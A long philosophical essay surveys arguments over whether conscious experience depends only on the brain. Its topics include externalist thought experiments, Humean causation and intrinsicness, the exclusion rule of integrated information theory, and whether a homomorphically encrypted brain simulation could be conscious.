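An externalist whose theory does imply a change can say that your memories change with it. When you compare today's sky with the sky of your childhood, the memory now represents yellow too, so you find no difference. This is consistent, but it means a person could be completely wrong about whether the sky has looked the same for 50 years. Pautz notes that Block's argument can't rule this out without assuming internalism. Block wrote that "we can assume the supervenience of qualia on the brain", which externalists deny.

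A later version of the story tests the historical theory. Suppose that human beings evolved on Inverted Earth, where the light has always been so strange that a yellow sky affects their eyes as a blue sky affects ours. Harold, on Earth, and Twin Harold, on Inverted Earth, look up at the same moment, and their brains are exactly alike. According to Dretske's theory, Harold experiences blue and Twin Harold experiences yellow. Nobody undergoes a change, so nobody fails to notice one. Rejecting this result requires relying on internalism or on some evidence for it.

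The appeal to ancestors only postpones the problem. Suppose your descendants stay on Inverted Earth and inherit the lenses. After enough generations, natural selection will have preserved their brain state because it tracked yellow. On this view, the sky at some point begins to look yellow to them, although their brains may be no different from yours. If the change is gradual, the sky could look slightly different to a child than to its parents because of how long the family had lived there.

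Externalists could give Swampman experiences by allowing functions to arise more quickly. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998), Lalor argues that Swampman's states come to have content, as long as there is a suitable causal reason why the structures behind them persist. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that Swampman's thoughts have meaning without evolution because they are well suited to matching the world. Both proposals are about what mental states represent. If an externalist used something like Lalor's to explain experience, Swampman might see nothing on his first day and see normally later, while saying throughout that he could see. The proposal would also bring back the problem of the traveller. The faster Swampman can acquire new functions, the faster the traveller's experience should change.

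### Experiences without their usual causes

People can have experiences without the usual external cause. A patient can feel pain in an untouched hand, and blind people can see shapes through electrodes in the visual cortex. Dreamers see faces with their eyes shut, and people with failing eyesight sometimes hallucinate detailed patterns and figures while fully awake. In each case, brain activity seems to be enough for the experience. Block, whom Pautz cites, adds that visual experience can survive extensive damage to the brain's motor and early sensory areas.

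This evidence is awkward for naive realism, the theory that seeing a tomato consists in a relation to the tomato. Naive realists have to explain hallucinations separately. *Defending internalism about unconscious phenomenal character* (2024) uses such cases, in which perception fails but an experience still occurs, to support internalism in a related dispute about colour.

Evidence from dreams and brain stimulation is a weaker objection to historical externalism. A dreamer's brain states still have the functions that evolution gave them, so on this view they still represent faces and colours. The same is true of patients stimulated with electrodes, who also have normal ancestors. To refute the theory, a researcher would have to stimulate a brain with no such past and establish that it had an experience. A real Swampman's report would not settle the question, because he would say that his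 thumb hurt whether or not he felt pain.

Aydede (2023), in *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?*, argues that hallucinations are still a problem for externalists of this kind. These externalists usually say that a hallucination and a normal perception are the same kind of experience if the person can't tell them apart. They also say that the redness we experience when we see a tomato is out in the world, on the tomato's surface. But when someone hallucinates a tomato, no such surface is present. Aydede concludes that the properties an experience represents can't constitute its character. An externalist may answer that a person can represent redness without any red thing being there, as a novelist can describe a unicorn. But then it is less clear in what sense the character of the experience is out in the world.

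People who have been blind from birth rarely report visual dreams, while people who lose their sight as adults often still see in their dreams years later. A person's past clearly matters here, but it also affects the brain, because a visual cortex that never receives signals from the eyes develops differently. An internalist can therefore say that the past is only a cause of the experience, like Henry's years without a dentist. However, some people born without an arm report feeling one. These reports count against the idea that a person must have learned to track an arm to feel it, but not against a theory that appeals to the person's ancestors, who had arms.

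The correlations between experiences and brain processes that Kim relied on don't favour internalism either. As Pautz points out, what the brain represents changes along with those processes. When Henry looks from a lemon to the sky, his brain goes from a state that normally tracks yellow to one that normally tracks blue.

### Similarities among experiences

Pautz's own argument for internalism relies on similarities among experiences. In *Naïve Realism v Representationalism*, he argues that if the brain's only function were to reveal external properties, these similarities should match well with those among the external things that cause the experiences. For several senses the match is poor, and the similarities among experiences fit those among the brain states involved much better.

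Smell provides the clearest examples. Carvone molecules come in two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway. Other pairs of mirror-image molecules smell alike. Increasing the concentration of a substance usually makes its smell stronger, but sometimes changes it completely. Nobody has found a chemical rule that predicts all this, but researchers have found that similar smells go with similar patterns of brain activity.

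The same is true of colours. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but blue surfaces don't reflect light more like purple surfaces than like green ones. Wavelengths of light also form a line from short to long, while the colours we see form a circle, in which purple joins blue to red. Researchers who recorded neurons in V4, a visual area important for colour, found that the similarities among the neurons' responses also formed a circle, with the hues in the same order.

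Pain intensity has a complicated relation to the strength, size and duration of its cause, but according to Pautz it increases in proportion to the firing rates of neurons in the regions that process pain. Loudness likewise corresponds more closely to the total activity of the auditory system than to the physical strength of the sound.

Pautz illustrates the consequence with two imaginary people. They look at the same tomato, and their eyes detect the same property of its surface in a biologically normal way, but their brains process the signals differently. On a tracking theory, they must have the same experience. Given the evidence about smell and colour, Pautz thinks their experiences would differ.

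One externalist reply is that the two people pick out different properties of the same surface, since the physical world has many properties. This protects the theory, but the properties may have nothing in common except their effect on a particular kind of brain. Craig French and Ian Phillips have developed a version of naive realism that allows the brain to contribute to what experience is like. Pautz grants that it accommodates this contribution but thinks it faces other empirical problems. David Hilbert and Colin Klein also defended externalism. In *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, Pautz (2014) answered that they had missed the evidence from psychophysics and neuroscience, which he regards as the best argument against externalism.

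Pautz may be right about his imaginary pair, but they detect the same property with different brains, while Davidson and Swampman have identical brains and different histories. The evidence from smell and colour suggests that differences in the brain affect experience, but other things could affect it too. Someone could hold that the brain determines how one smell differs from another, but that a creature smells anything at all only if its nose and brain evolved to detect chemicals. Everyone in these studies has an ordinary evolutionary history, so their reports are consistent with this mixed theory.

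Pautz goes further on grounds of simplicity. If brain activity explains the differences among smells, colours and pains, it is natural to suppose that it explains all experience, including the experience of shape. On the mixed theory, history would explain none of these differences and would only determine whether there was any experience at all. An externalist will answer that history is still needed to explain why the experience of a tomato is of something round, so the dispute returns to the case of the brain in the empty universe.

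## Whether being conscious is an intrinsic property

Phenomenal internalists usually restrict their claim to duplicates under the same laws of nature. This restriction matters if, as one influential view holds, the laws that apply to a person's brain, and even what causes what inside it, depend on everything that ever happens in the universe. The restriction seems harmless because most people assume that the same physics applies to the brain as to everything else.

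### Causes as universal regularities

Humeanism, named after David Hume, is the view that the universe consists of local qualities spread over space and time, and that all other facts, including facts about causes, supervene on their arrangement. Its modern form comes mostly from David Lewis. In the simplest version, one event causes another if events of the first type always come with events of the second type, so a bonfire causes smoke because every bonfire, anywhere, comes with smoke.

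Suppose a signal from Henry's jaw arrives at 12:05 and his insula then becomes active. On the simple theory, whether the signal causes the activity depends on what happens after every signal of that type. If one such signal isn't followed by that type of activity, even on a planet ten billion light years away or a million years from now, then Henry's signal doesn't cause the activity in his insula.

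Present-day Humeans hold more careful theories. According to Lewis, the laws of nature are the true statements that describe the whole universe with the best combination of simplicity and information. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and the laws help determine what would have happened without the first. On this view, one odd nerve signal would make little difference. But if the rest of the universe were different enough, the laws would still be different, and so would what causes what in Henry's head.

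Hawthorne (2004), in *Why Humeans are out of their minds*, used consciousness to attack this view. He relied on two premises:

1. Any exact duplicate of a region that wholly contains me also contains a being with my conscious life.
2. There are causal requirements on my conscious life.

Suppose Henry's toothache requires some events in his brain to cause others. If Humeans are right, whether they do depends partly on what happens elsewhere in the universe. A duplicate of Henry could then exist in a universe where the same brain events occur but don't cause one another. The duplicate would have no toothache, which contradicts the premise that being conscious is an intrinsic property. Nothing from the distant events would need to reach him, just as nothing needs to reach a woman in Lisbon for her husband's death at sea to make her a widow.

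Functionalists accept the second premise by definition, and so does anyone who thinks that experience requires parts of the brain to affect one another. Hawthorne's argument therefore threatens any causal theory of experience combined with a Humean theory of causation, not just functionalism. As Friend (2021) notes in *Why I'm not a Humean*, Lewis himself accepted that the causal roles of his brain states were not entirely local, though he called this "an unpleasant surprise".

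### Laws for one region

Weatherson (2007), in *Humeans Aren't Out of Their Minds*, replies that Hawthorne's conclusion doesn't follow. Humeans say that whether a region contains one event causing another is generally extrinsic, but some regions might contain causes whatever surrounds them. Weatherson compares this with containing an uncle. A man alone in Henry's kitchen may be an uncle only because his sister has a child in another city, so a duplicate of the kitchen need not contain an uncle. But any duplicate of the whole Earth, from its formation to its destruction, contains uncles.

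Weatherson illustrates the point with a deliberately implausible theory, on which one event causes another if events like the first, within 50 miles of it, are always followed by events like the second. On this theory, what happens inside Ford's Theatre would not settle whether Booth's shot caused Lincoln's death, but what happens within 50 miles of the theatre would.

Hawthorne's argument concerns a much smaller region, a single human body. Weatherson thinks a theory like Lewis's can cover this case too. If a universe were patched together from two large pieces with quite different regularities, the best description of it would give each piece its own laws. Similarly, if a duplicate of Henry existed in a universe with otherwise alien regularities, one law of that universe might be that our physics holds inside his body. This law would be informative, because a body contains billions of billions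 of interacting particles. It would also be fairly simple to state, because a body has a reasonably sharp edge. Events in the duplicate's brain would then cause one another just as they do in Henry's.

Weatherson's reply protects Hawthorne's first premise only if there are such local laws in every possible universe that contains a duplicate. In *Why Humean Causation is Extrinsic*, Pallies (2019) describes universes without them. In one, the duplicate floats alone in a void. Particles constantly cross the boundary of an ordinary body, but because nothing exists outside the duplicate, its particles appear from nowhere at its edge and vanish there. Mass and energy are not conserved, so a statement that they are conserved is false and cannot be a law.

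In another universe, billions of very different planets form a circle, one of them a duplicate of Earth. At the centre, an author writes stories in a notebook, and whatever she describes happens on one of the planets a second later. This regularity is far simpler than a separate list of laws for each planet, so on Lewis's theory it is a law. Suppose she writes about a signal from a man's jaw and then about activity in his insula. If the signal hadn't occurred, she would still have written about the activity, and it would still have happened. So the signal doesn't cause the activity, even though the man's brain is exactly like Henry's.

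Pallies also describes Plenitude World, in which every possible pattern of the fundamental properties occurs somewhere. A single sentence describes this universe, and Pallies argues that this sentence would be a law and would leave no room for local laws. The universe contains infinitely many duplicates of Henry, but the signal doesn't cause the activity in any of them.

A Humean could answer that the sentence gives no information about any particular place, so a better description would add local laws. But infinitely many regions have an equal claim to local laws, and including them all would make the description far too complicated. A Humean could also deny that Plenitude World is possible, as Lewis's own restrictions on possible universes imply. Pallies replies that a smaller version, containing every pattern of up to some large number of objects, would work just as well. Weatherson is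 right that Hawthorne's premises don't strictly imply his conclusion, but a Humean who relies on local laws has to answer all these cases.

### Weaker and stronger premises

Friend accepts Pallies's reply but thinks that Hawthorne's first premise is too strong. Dretske, Lewis and naive realists all deny, for reasons that have nothing to do with this argument, that a duplicate must have exactly the same experiences. Friend therefore replaces both premises:

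1. There is some region wholly containing me such that any exact duplicate of it contains a being with some conscious life.
2. There are causal requirements on having any conscious life at all, both for me and for my conscious duplicates in such regions.

The region can be as large as our whole universe, and the duplicate's experiences can be quite different from the original's. Humeans can't guarantee even this much, because a duplicate of our entire universe might be a small part of Plenitude World. They would have to say that whether Henry is conscious depends partly on there being nothing beyond a certain point. Shumener (2021), in *Humeans are out of this world*, makes a related argument without mentioning consciousness. She argues that the laws of nature are intrinsic to the universe, whereas Humeanism implies that they are extrinsic.

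Humeans have a reason to accept that causation depends on the whole universe. Nobody can see a tie between a cause and its effect, so a region where one event causes another would look just like one where the same events occur in the same order by chance. Friend points out that no similar reason applies to consciousness because, for the person concerned, being conscious is plainly different from not being conscious.

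A Humean can agree and still reject Friend's first premise. An unconscious duplicate of Henry would not notice that it lacked consciousness, because it would not notice anything. Henry can know that he is conscious without knowing everything his consciousness depends on, just as Pautz's daughter can recognize a heart without knowing about evolution. Friend's point removes one motive for making consciousness depend on the whole universe, but a Humean who already accepts a causal theory of experience has another.

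Friend's defence of the second premise is more persuasive. It involves Henry and an exact duplicate of him in another city, whose brains are doing exactly the same thing. Henry's frontal lobes and all of the duplicate except the duplicate's own frontal lobes make up a scattered object. Every part of this object is as active as the corresponding part of Henry, but Friend thinks that calling it conscious would be wild speculation. The reason seems to be that Henry's frontal lobes don't affect the rest of the duplicate's brain. If a surgeon connected the two with very fast cables, we would be much less sure that the object wasn't conscious. Distance alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since people remain conscious when the forces on a theme-park ride slightly distort their brains.

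Someone who thinks the pattern of firing is enough for experience will not share this judgement, or the same judgement about Zuboff's scattered neurons. Friend also cites Fischer and colleagues (2016), who found that coma was associated with damage to a small part of the brainstem connected to two areas of cortex. But such damage changes the cortex's activity as well as its connections, so the finding does little to show which of them consciousness depends on.

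### Causation without distant regularities

Hawthorne's argument doesn't affect people who think causation is intrinsic. Suppose the signal from Henry's jaw causes activity in his insula because of the process that links them, in which ions cross membranes and each stretch of nerve excites the next. Any region that contains the whole process then also contains the causation, whatever happens in other galaxies. Both of Hawthorne's premises can be true, and so can both of Friend's. Philosophers who think things have causal powers of their own can take this view. So can a Humean who gives up the link between causes and universal regularities, though few have done so.

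Friend thinks these philosophers must concede that if consciousness makes a difference to what a person observes, and consciousness depends on causal relations, then some causal relations, those in the person's own brain, do too.

Weatherson mentions a more general difficulty. People often say that an absence caused something, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it, and the philosopher Ned Hall has argued that this is hard to reconcile with the view that causation is intrinsic. The silence of an inhibitory neuron in Henry's brain is such an absence, but it falls within any region that includes his whole brain. Dependence on that silence is much milder than dependence on events in other galaxies.

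### All of Henry except a finger

Weatherson also gives a reason unrelated to laws for doubting that a duplicate of a conscious being must have the same conscious life. In his example, Tweedledee is looking at a perfectly symmetrical landscape, with a bird singing behind each ear, and has an overwhelming feeling of symmetry. Tweedledum faces an identical scene, and part of his body is an exact duplicate of Tweedledee. But he also has sensors in his skin and extra brain cells that make him feel magnetic fields, and a magnetic disturbance on his left gives him a jarring sensation. He has no feeling of symmetry, even though he contains a duplicate of someone who has one. Weatherson concludes that some feelings depend partly on the absence of other feelings.

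If being conscious is intrinsic, the part of Tweedledum that duplicates Tweedledee should feel perfect symmetry while Tweedledum himself feels a jolt. The same problem arises for everyone, even people with no extra senses.

Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, uses it to attack the idea that atoms determine everything intrinsic about the things they make up. Suppose that Henry loses his left index finger in an accident at 12:10. Let Henry-minus be everything in Henry before the accident except that finger. The argument goes as follows:

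1. Being conscious is an intrinsic property.
2. The properties of some atoms, with their spatial and causal relations to one another, fix whether they compose an object and what intrinsic properties it has.
3. Immediately after the accident, Henry's remaining atoms compose a conscious man.
4. Immediately before the accident, the same atoms had the same properties and the same relations to one another.
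5. So immediately before the accident they composed a conscious being, Henry-minus, who was not Henry because Henry had another finger.
6. But there was only one conscious being in Henry's chair.

Blood starts to clot when someone loses a finger, so the fourth step isn't quite true of real accidents. Merricks therefore also considers the first instant after the finger loses a single atom, before the other atoms have reacted. This makes the problem worse, because leaving out different combinations of Henry's ten fingers gives 1,023 conscious beings besides Henry, and leaving out different atoms gives vastly more.

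A similar puzzle arises about time if, as some philosophers think, people extend through time as they do through space. Suppose Henry dies at 80, while someone else lives 80 years exactly like Henry's and then another ten. The first 80 years of the longer life are just like the whole of Henry, yet we don't count them as a person in addition to the one who lives to 90.

Denying that Henry-minus exists doesn't save the idea about atoms, because the remaining atoms do compose something after the accident. Merricks accepts the first step and rejects the second. He argues that being conscious is intrinsic because a conscious being could be the only thing in existence. Many theists believe that God could have existed without creating anything. By contrast, nothing could be three feet from a dog if it were the only thing in existence.

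Merricks's view contradicts even the weak claim that mental facts supervene on the physical state of the whole world. Suppose one universe contains only a duplicate of Henry after the accident, and another contains only a duplicate of Henry-minus. If Henry is conscious after the accident but Henry-minus isn't, and being conscious is intrinsic, then the two universes could be alike in every atom and still differ in whether anyone is conscious.

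### Whether isolation matters

Hawley (1998), in *Merricks on Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic*, prefers to keep the idea about atoms and deny that being conscious is intrinsic. A property isn't intrinsic just because something could have it while alone in the universe, since being the only thing in the universe also meets that condition and isn't intrinsic. After the accident, Henry's atoms seem to form a conscious being partly because they are suitably isolated, with no finger attached to them.

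Merricks argued that a single atom in a finger is far too trivial to make the difference between being conscious and not. Hawley answers that if Henry grew an extra toe, he would still be conscious, only slightly larger. The object made up of all of him except the new toe would not be conscious, but that object isn't Henry. She adds that if being conscious is intrinsic and atoms don't determine it, Merricks has to explain why conscious beings appear exactly where atoms are suitably isolated.

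In *On Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic* (1998), Merricks replies that he never suggested an extra toe would make anyone unconscious. His objection was that a single atom far from the brain could make the difference between two objects in whether they are conscious at all, and Hawley still has to accept this. He grants that the link with isolation is mysterious, but thinks it is equally mysterious if being conscious isn't intrinsic.

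Merricks is right that Hawley's toe example doesn't remove the oddity. But the oddity may come from how we count conscious beings, in which case it is no mystery why one atom matters.

### "Conscious" as a word like "rock"

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, develops this explanation using maximal properties, such as being a house. A property is maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it do not have it themselves. For example, a boulder contains many large parts that are atom-for-atom duplicates of smaller rocks, but nobody calls these parts rocks, because they are inside a bigger one. Being a rock is therefore not intrinsic, since it depends partly on whether the object is part of a larger rock. This is no reason to doubt that atoms determine which things are rocks.

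Sider thinks that "conscious" works the same way. Henry-minus has a working brain and moves and sounds like Henry. The only reason not to call it conscious seems to be that it is part of something slightly larger with an equally good claim to be conscious. Sider introduces the word "conscious*" for what Henry and Henry-minus share, which is everything consciousness requires apart from not being part of a larger thing of the same kind. Being conscious* is intrinsic. One atom in a finger can then determine whether an object counts as conscious, but not whether it has a full range of experiences or, like a doorknob, none. Speakers use the narrower word "conscious" because it keeps the number of people they count and talk about manageable.

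In *Maximality and Consciousness* (2003), Merricks objects that if Henry-minus has everything that Henry's experience involves, then thousands of beings are sitting in Henry's chair with a toothache, whether or not we call them conscious. Henry also couldn't tell by introspection whether he was conscious or only conscious*. And if some of these beings wouldn't survive a haircut, Merricks says, getting one would be morally like murder. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, likewise argues that physicalists can avoid having many conscious subjects only by accepting many things in a state that differs trivially from consciousness and matters morally in much the same way.

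Sider answers that the members of the crowd share one brain and nearly all their other parts, so their experiences aren't distinct or independent. This seems right about Henry's toothache. One burst of activity in the insula is still one burst even though there are 1,024 ways to draw a boundary around it, just as one candle in a lantern is still one candle even though the lantern minus a screw also contains it. A haircut doesn't stop any pain or thought. The example of the finger gives no independent reason to think that each being must have its own experience, though Merricks can still insist on it.

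If Sider is right, the argument shows only that ownership of an experience depends on surroundings. The state of Henry-minus may still be enough to determine that a toothache is occurring there. The finger affects only whether we assign the toothache to Henry-minus or to the slightly larger object that contains it. A phenomenal internalist can accept this by claiming only that exact duplicates are alike in being conscious*.

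### The exclusion rule of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory includes a rule for choosing among overlapping systems, so its supporters can't treat the choice as merely verbal. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, describes the theory's measure, Φ (phi), roughly as how much a system constrains its own past and future states through the connections among its parts. Under this exclusion rule, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than every system that overlaps it, whether smaller or larger. The rule is meant to explain why Henry is one conscious being, and why neither his brain minus a neuron nor his whole family is another.

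The theory's supporters also say that experience is intrinsic, because it exists for the system that has it, not for an observer. But whether a system has the most Φ depends on what it is connected to. Mørch compares this to being the tallest person in a room, which can change when someone taller walks in.

The following example uses a crude substitute for Φ, which is laborious to calculate. The substitute is the smallest total strength of connections that someone would have to cut to divide a system in two. Suppose a system has four parts. A connection of strength 5 joins parts 1 and 2, a connection of strength 1 joins parts 3 and 4, and connections of strength 3 join part 1 to part 3 and part 2 to part 4. An engineer then adds a connection of strength 2 between parts 3 and 4.

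| System | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Parts 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Parts 3 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All four parts | 4 | 6 |
| Any other combination | 3 at most | 3 at most |

Before the change, the weakest way to divide the whole system is to cut off part 3 or part 4. Either cut breaks connections of strength 3 and 1, which gives a score of 4. Parts 1 and 2 score higher on their own, so by the exclusion rule they are a conscious system. After the change, any division of the whole system breaks connections with a total strength of at least 6. The four parts together are now the conscious system, and parts 1 and 2 no longer have an experience of their own. But the engineer hasn't touched parts 1 and 2, and if no signal has passed through the new connection, everything in and between them is exactly as it was.

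Mørch gives a more dramatic example with whole brains connected in a grid. With ten brains, the grid has much less Φ than each brain, so each person is conscious. But the theory implies that the Φ of a suitable grid grows with its size. When someone adds perhaps the trillionth brain, the grid's Φ exceeds that of each brain, and everyone in it instantly loses their own consciousness, including people very far from the new connection. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, told Mørch that random noise in the connections would at some point stop the grid's Φ from growing. This may keep it below the Φ of a real brain. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible, and that even a noisy grid might have more Φ than conscious things simpler than brains.

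Mørch argues that nearly every theory of consciousness faces a version of this problem, because three attractive claims conflict:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- More fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

A global workspace theorist, for example, has to explain why Henry's brain minus one neuron isn't a second conscious system, since it also broadcasts information. The theorist can use Sider's answer, because the two systems are almost identical and the same broadcasting occurs in both. That answer works less well for integrated information theory. The pair and the group of four in the example are organized quite differently, so on this theory their experiences should differ. The exclusion rule therefore determines which experience occurs, not just which system has it.

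Supporters of the theory could accept that consciousness is extrinsic in the philosopher's sense. When they call experience intrinsic, they mean that it exists for its own system, which may not imply that duplicates always have the same experience. They already accept that disabling a silent neuron can change an experience, but that neuron is part of the conscious system, while a new connection on the far side of the grid isn't part of Henry's brain.

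They could instead drop the exclusion rule. Parts 1 and 2 would then keep their experience when the engineer changed their neighbours. But every overlapping system with some Φ would also be conscious, including large pieces of Henry's brain, his family and the solar system. Mørch adds that this wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Φ itself is in one sense extrinsic.

Mørch suggests that the theory's best option may be to give up the third claim and say that consciousness is not constituted by anything more fundamental. High Φ might then bring about an intrinsic state of consciousness without being identical to it. A familiar worry about such views is that physical causes already seem to explain everything people do, which leaves consciousness with no effects.

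The grid raises a further problem for this option. If consciousness is an intrinsic state of Henry's brain, connecting the last brain to the grid on another continent would end that state at once, which the locality principle forbids. Supporters could add a delay, so that Henry lost consciousness only after a signal could have reached him. But he would then stay conscious for a moment after the grid around him had more Φ, so the exclusion rule would need an exception.

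## Encrypted computations and what can be read off a physical state

Even if a machine's physical state determines an experience, people may be unable to work out from that state what the experience is, or whether there is one. The clearest example would be a computer that simulated a brain in encrypted form, because its states would all look random to anyone without the key. One writer concludes from such cases that physics leaves something out, and two others that no computer can simulate a human experience.

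### Computing on hidden data

Suppose someone wants to hide the bits 1001 using the key 0011. They compare the two strings position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1010. Comparing 1010 with the same key in the same way gives back 1001. But the key 1100 turns 1010 into 0110, so the same four bits can hide a binary nine or a binary six. Each of the 16 possible keys gives a different message, so someone who sees only 1010 can learn only the message's length.

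People who don't know the key can still compute with the hidden message. If they flip the first bit of 1010, they get 0010, which the key 0011 turns into 0001 and the key 1100 turns into 1110. Either way, the first hidden bit has flipped. But they can't compute an encrypted answer to whether two hidden bits are both 1, because the right operation depends on the key.

Fully homomorphic encryption removes this limit. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that each step of the computation produces a new encrypted result, which decrypts to the result of the same step in the original computation.

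In a simple version, the key is a secret number, say 7. To hide a bit, someone adds it to a multiple of 7, so a 0 might become 21 and a 1 might become 36. The remainder after dividing by 7 gives the bit back. A computer without the key can multiply 21 by 36 to get 756. This leaves a remainder of 0, which correctly indicates that the hidden bits are not both 1. To reverse a hidden bit, the computer subtracts the encrypted number from 1, so 36 becomes −35, which hides a 0. These two operations are enough to build a circuit for any program that runs for a limited number of steps.

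This version is easy to break. Every hidden 0 is a multiple of 7, so anyone who collects a few of them can probably find the key as their highest common factor. Secure schemes add a small random error to each number. These errors grow at every step and would eventually make the message unrecoverable. To prevent this, Gentry's computer regularly refreshes the data by running the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same message with a smaller error, without revealing the message.

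Nobody has proved that any such scheme is secure. A proof would have to settle the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Gentry's scheme relies on the apparent difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. It also relies on the assumption that the encrypted copy of the key reveals nothing about the key. Aaronson's *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* mentions a 2002 proof that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way. Gentry's scheme avoids this by making random choices, and Aaronson knew of no quantum attack on it.

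### The key in another galaxy

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether a computer running an encrypted simulation of your brain would produce your consciousness if the only key were hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer would seem to be shuffling random strings. Aaronson credits the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker, though it is often attributed to Aaronson himself.

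*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list message, presents a dilemma about such a simulation. If it is conscious, it somehow has access to its own mental states without the key. If it isn't, it is a philosophical zombie, which acts like a conscious person but has no experiences. The first option is less puzzling than it looks, because a computer can change a hidden value without decrypting it, as it did when it flipped the bit hidden in 1010. When a computer simulates Henry noticing that his tooth still hurts, each operation changes the hidden values by changing the encrypted ones. The simulated Henry doesn't need the key to notice the pain, just as the real Henry doesn't need a map of his neurons.

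In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson describes a related case by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key for encrypting more, but not the private key for reading them. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. If encrypted simulations can be conscious, she has now read the emails. But extracting the emails' contents would take as long as breaking the code. Running the computation backwards would free her from the encryption, but she would forget what she had read. One reader, Matt Leifer, asks what would happen if everyone else encrypted themselves too, since they could then ask her what the emails said.

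In answer to Drucker's question, Aaronson tentatively suggests that a conscious system must not only compute but also keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into irreversible large-scale records. These fluctuations might not be encrypted, so a conscious simulation might leak information. Aaronson says he has no convincing independent argument for this requirement, only a list of puzzles that it would solve. He accepts that the requirement also makes experience depend on the distant future, because someone might have to wait billions of years to find out whether a record was irreversible.

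### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, turns Drucker's question into an argument. She assumes that each physical state of the universe goes with exactly one mental state, which may include many minds. She then argues as follows:

1. A computer running a suitable program can be conscious.
2. Fully homomorphic encryption can be secure, even against quantum computers.
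3. If a conscious computation is encrypted and the key is nearby, the computation is still conscious.
4. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference. By repeating this, we can move it a light-year away.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.
6. So a computation can be conscious when no key exists anywhere.
7. Nobody could then efficiently work out its experiences from the physical state of the universe.

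"Efficiently" means, roughly, in a time that doesn't explode as the key gets longer, using any computer that physics allows.

### Whether encryption keeps the right structure

Taylor supports the third step by comparing encryption to running one computer inside another, which people who believe in conscious computers already accept. She also imagines a company that employs simulated brains, some of which write papers about consciousness. She thinks it would be strange if the company could get the same papers without anyone experiencing anything, just by encrypting the workers and decrypting their work.

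The papers alone don't prove that anyone experienced anything, since a vast table of prepared answers could also contain them. A computationalist's better reason to accept the third step is that encryption preserves the structure of the computation. If we group the encrypted states that the key would turn into the same state of the original program, the groups follow one another just as the original states do, and would do so even for inputs that never arrive. If each bit of the original state is encrypted as its own large number in its own part of the memory, the separate parts correspond too. The encrypted computer therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for running a program, while a falling rock doesn't.

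*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* gives the general principle that if a property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organization, any system with the same organization has the property, even if people call it a simulation. But encrypting a computation changes its organization somewhat. Each hidden bit can be encrypted in many ways, so many of the machine's states correspond to the same state of the program.

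Encryption also changes which parts of the computer are active. When an ordinary program reaches an instruction such as "if the tooth hurts, reach for an aspirin", it carries out only one of the alternatives. If the bit that decides between them is encrypted, the computer has to compute both, including the one it would otherwise have skipped, and then combine them in a way that cancels the wrong one. This shouldn't matter to functionalists who define experiences by dispositions, because the hidden values have the same dispositions as before. But functionalists who count only actual causes have to decide whether the cancelled alternative contributes to the experience.

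Supporters of integrated information theory reject the first step of the argument because they deny that the simulation has any experience for encryption to remove. According to *Consciousness* (2014), simulating a brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a massive star doesn't bend space around the computer. On this theory, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical computer, which would probably break up into many small systems with little integrated information.

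### Losing the key

In the fourth step, Taylor argues that if the distance to the key mattered, consciousness would have to disappear at a particular centimetre or fade gradually, with no effect on the results of the computation. This is convincing if the computer runs the whole simulation, surroundings included, before anyone decrypts it, but less convincing if the simulated Henry is controlling a robot. A decoder can turn his encrypted outputs into a hand movement within a second if the key is nearby, but the movement would take years if the key were a light-year away. Functionalists could say that this delay matters if they define a toothache by its effects on bodies, but not if they define it by signals inside the nervous system.

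Taylor relies on locality in space in the fifth step. She asks whether her consciousness could depend directly on an event a light-year away that she can't observe. If such an event immediately affected her behaviour, people could use it to send signals faster than light. If it affected only her consciousness, she would behave the same with or without consciousness, which raises the same problems as zombies. The first point is right, but the second case doesn't conflict with physics. A husband's distant death makes a woman a widow without immediately affecting her physically, and some theories hold that being conscious is relational in a similar way.

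A better reason to accept the fifth step is that a key is a number, and burning the paper it is written on doesn't destroy the number. Taylor imagines that someone destroys the key and someone else later guesses it. If the key's existence mattered, the consciousness would apparently stop and then start again. A comment in an online discussion of Aaronson's talk similarly says that the key lets someone prove the computation is conscious but isn't itself the consciousness.

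A machine that refreshes its data by Gentry's method also keeps an encrypted copy of the key. In the usual schemes, this copy and the other public information normally determine the key, although nobody can feasibly calculate it. The machine's state then determines what each encrypted number stands for, even if no readable copy of the key remains. In the four-bit cipher, by contrast, 1010 fits all 16 keys equally well. If 1010 encrypts a nine, that depends on 0011 as much as on 1010, and either string could be called the key to the other.

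Vanessa Kosoy disagrees with Taylor's conclusion. In a comment on Aaronson's post, she sketches an argument that Alice would experience nothing inside the encryption unless she knew the private key. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, provides the framework for the argument. In this framework, the universe runs a program if physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs. Alice judges this using her own model of the world. Without the key, she can't predict how the encrypted states would differ if she behaved differently, so according to her model the computer isn't running her.

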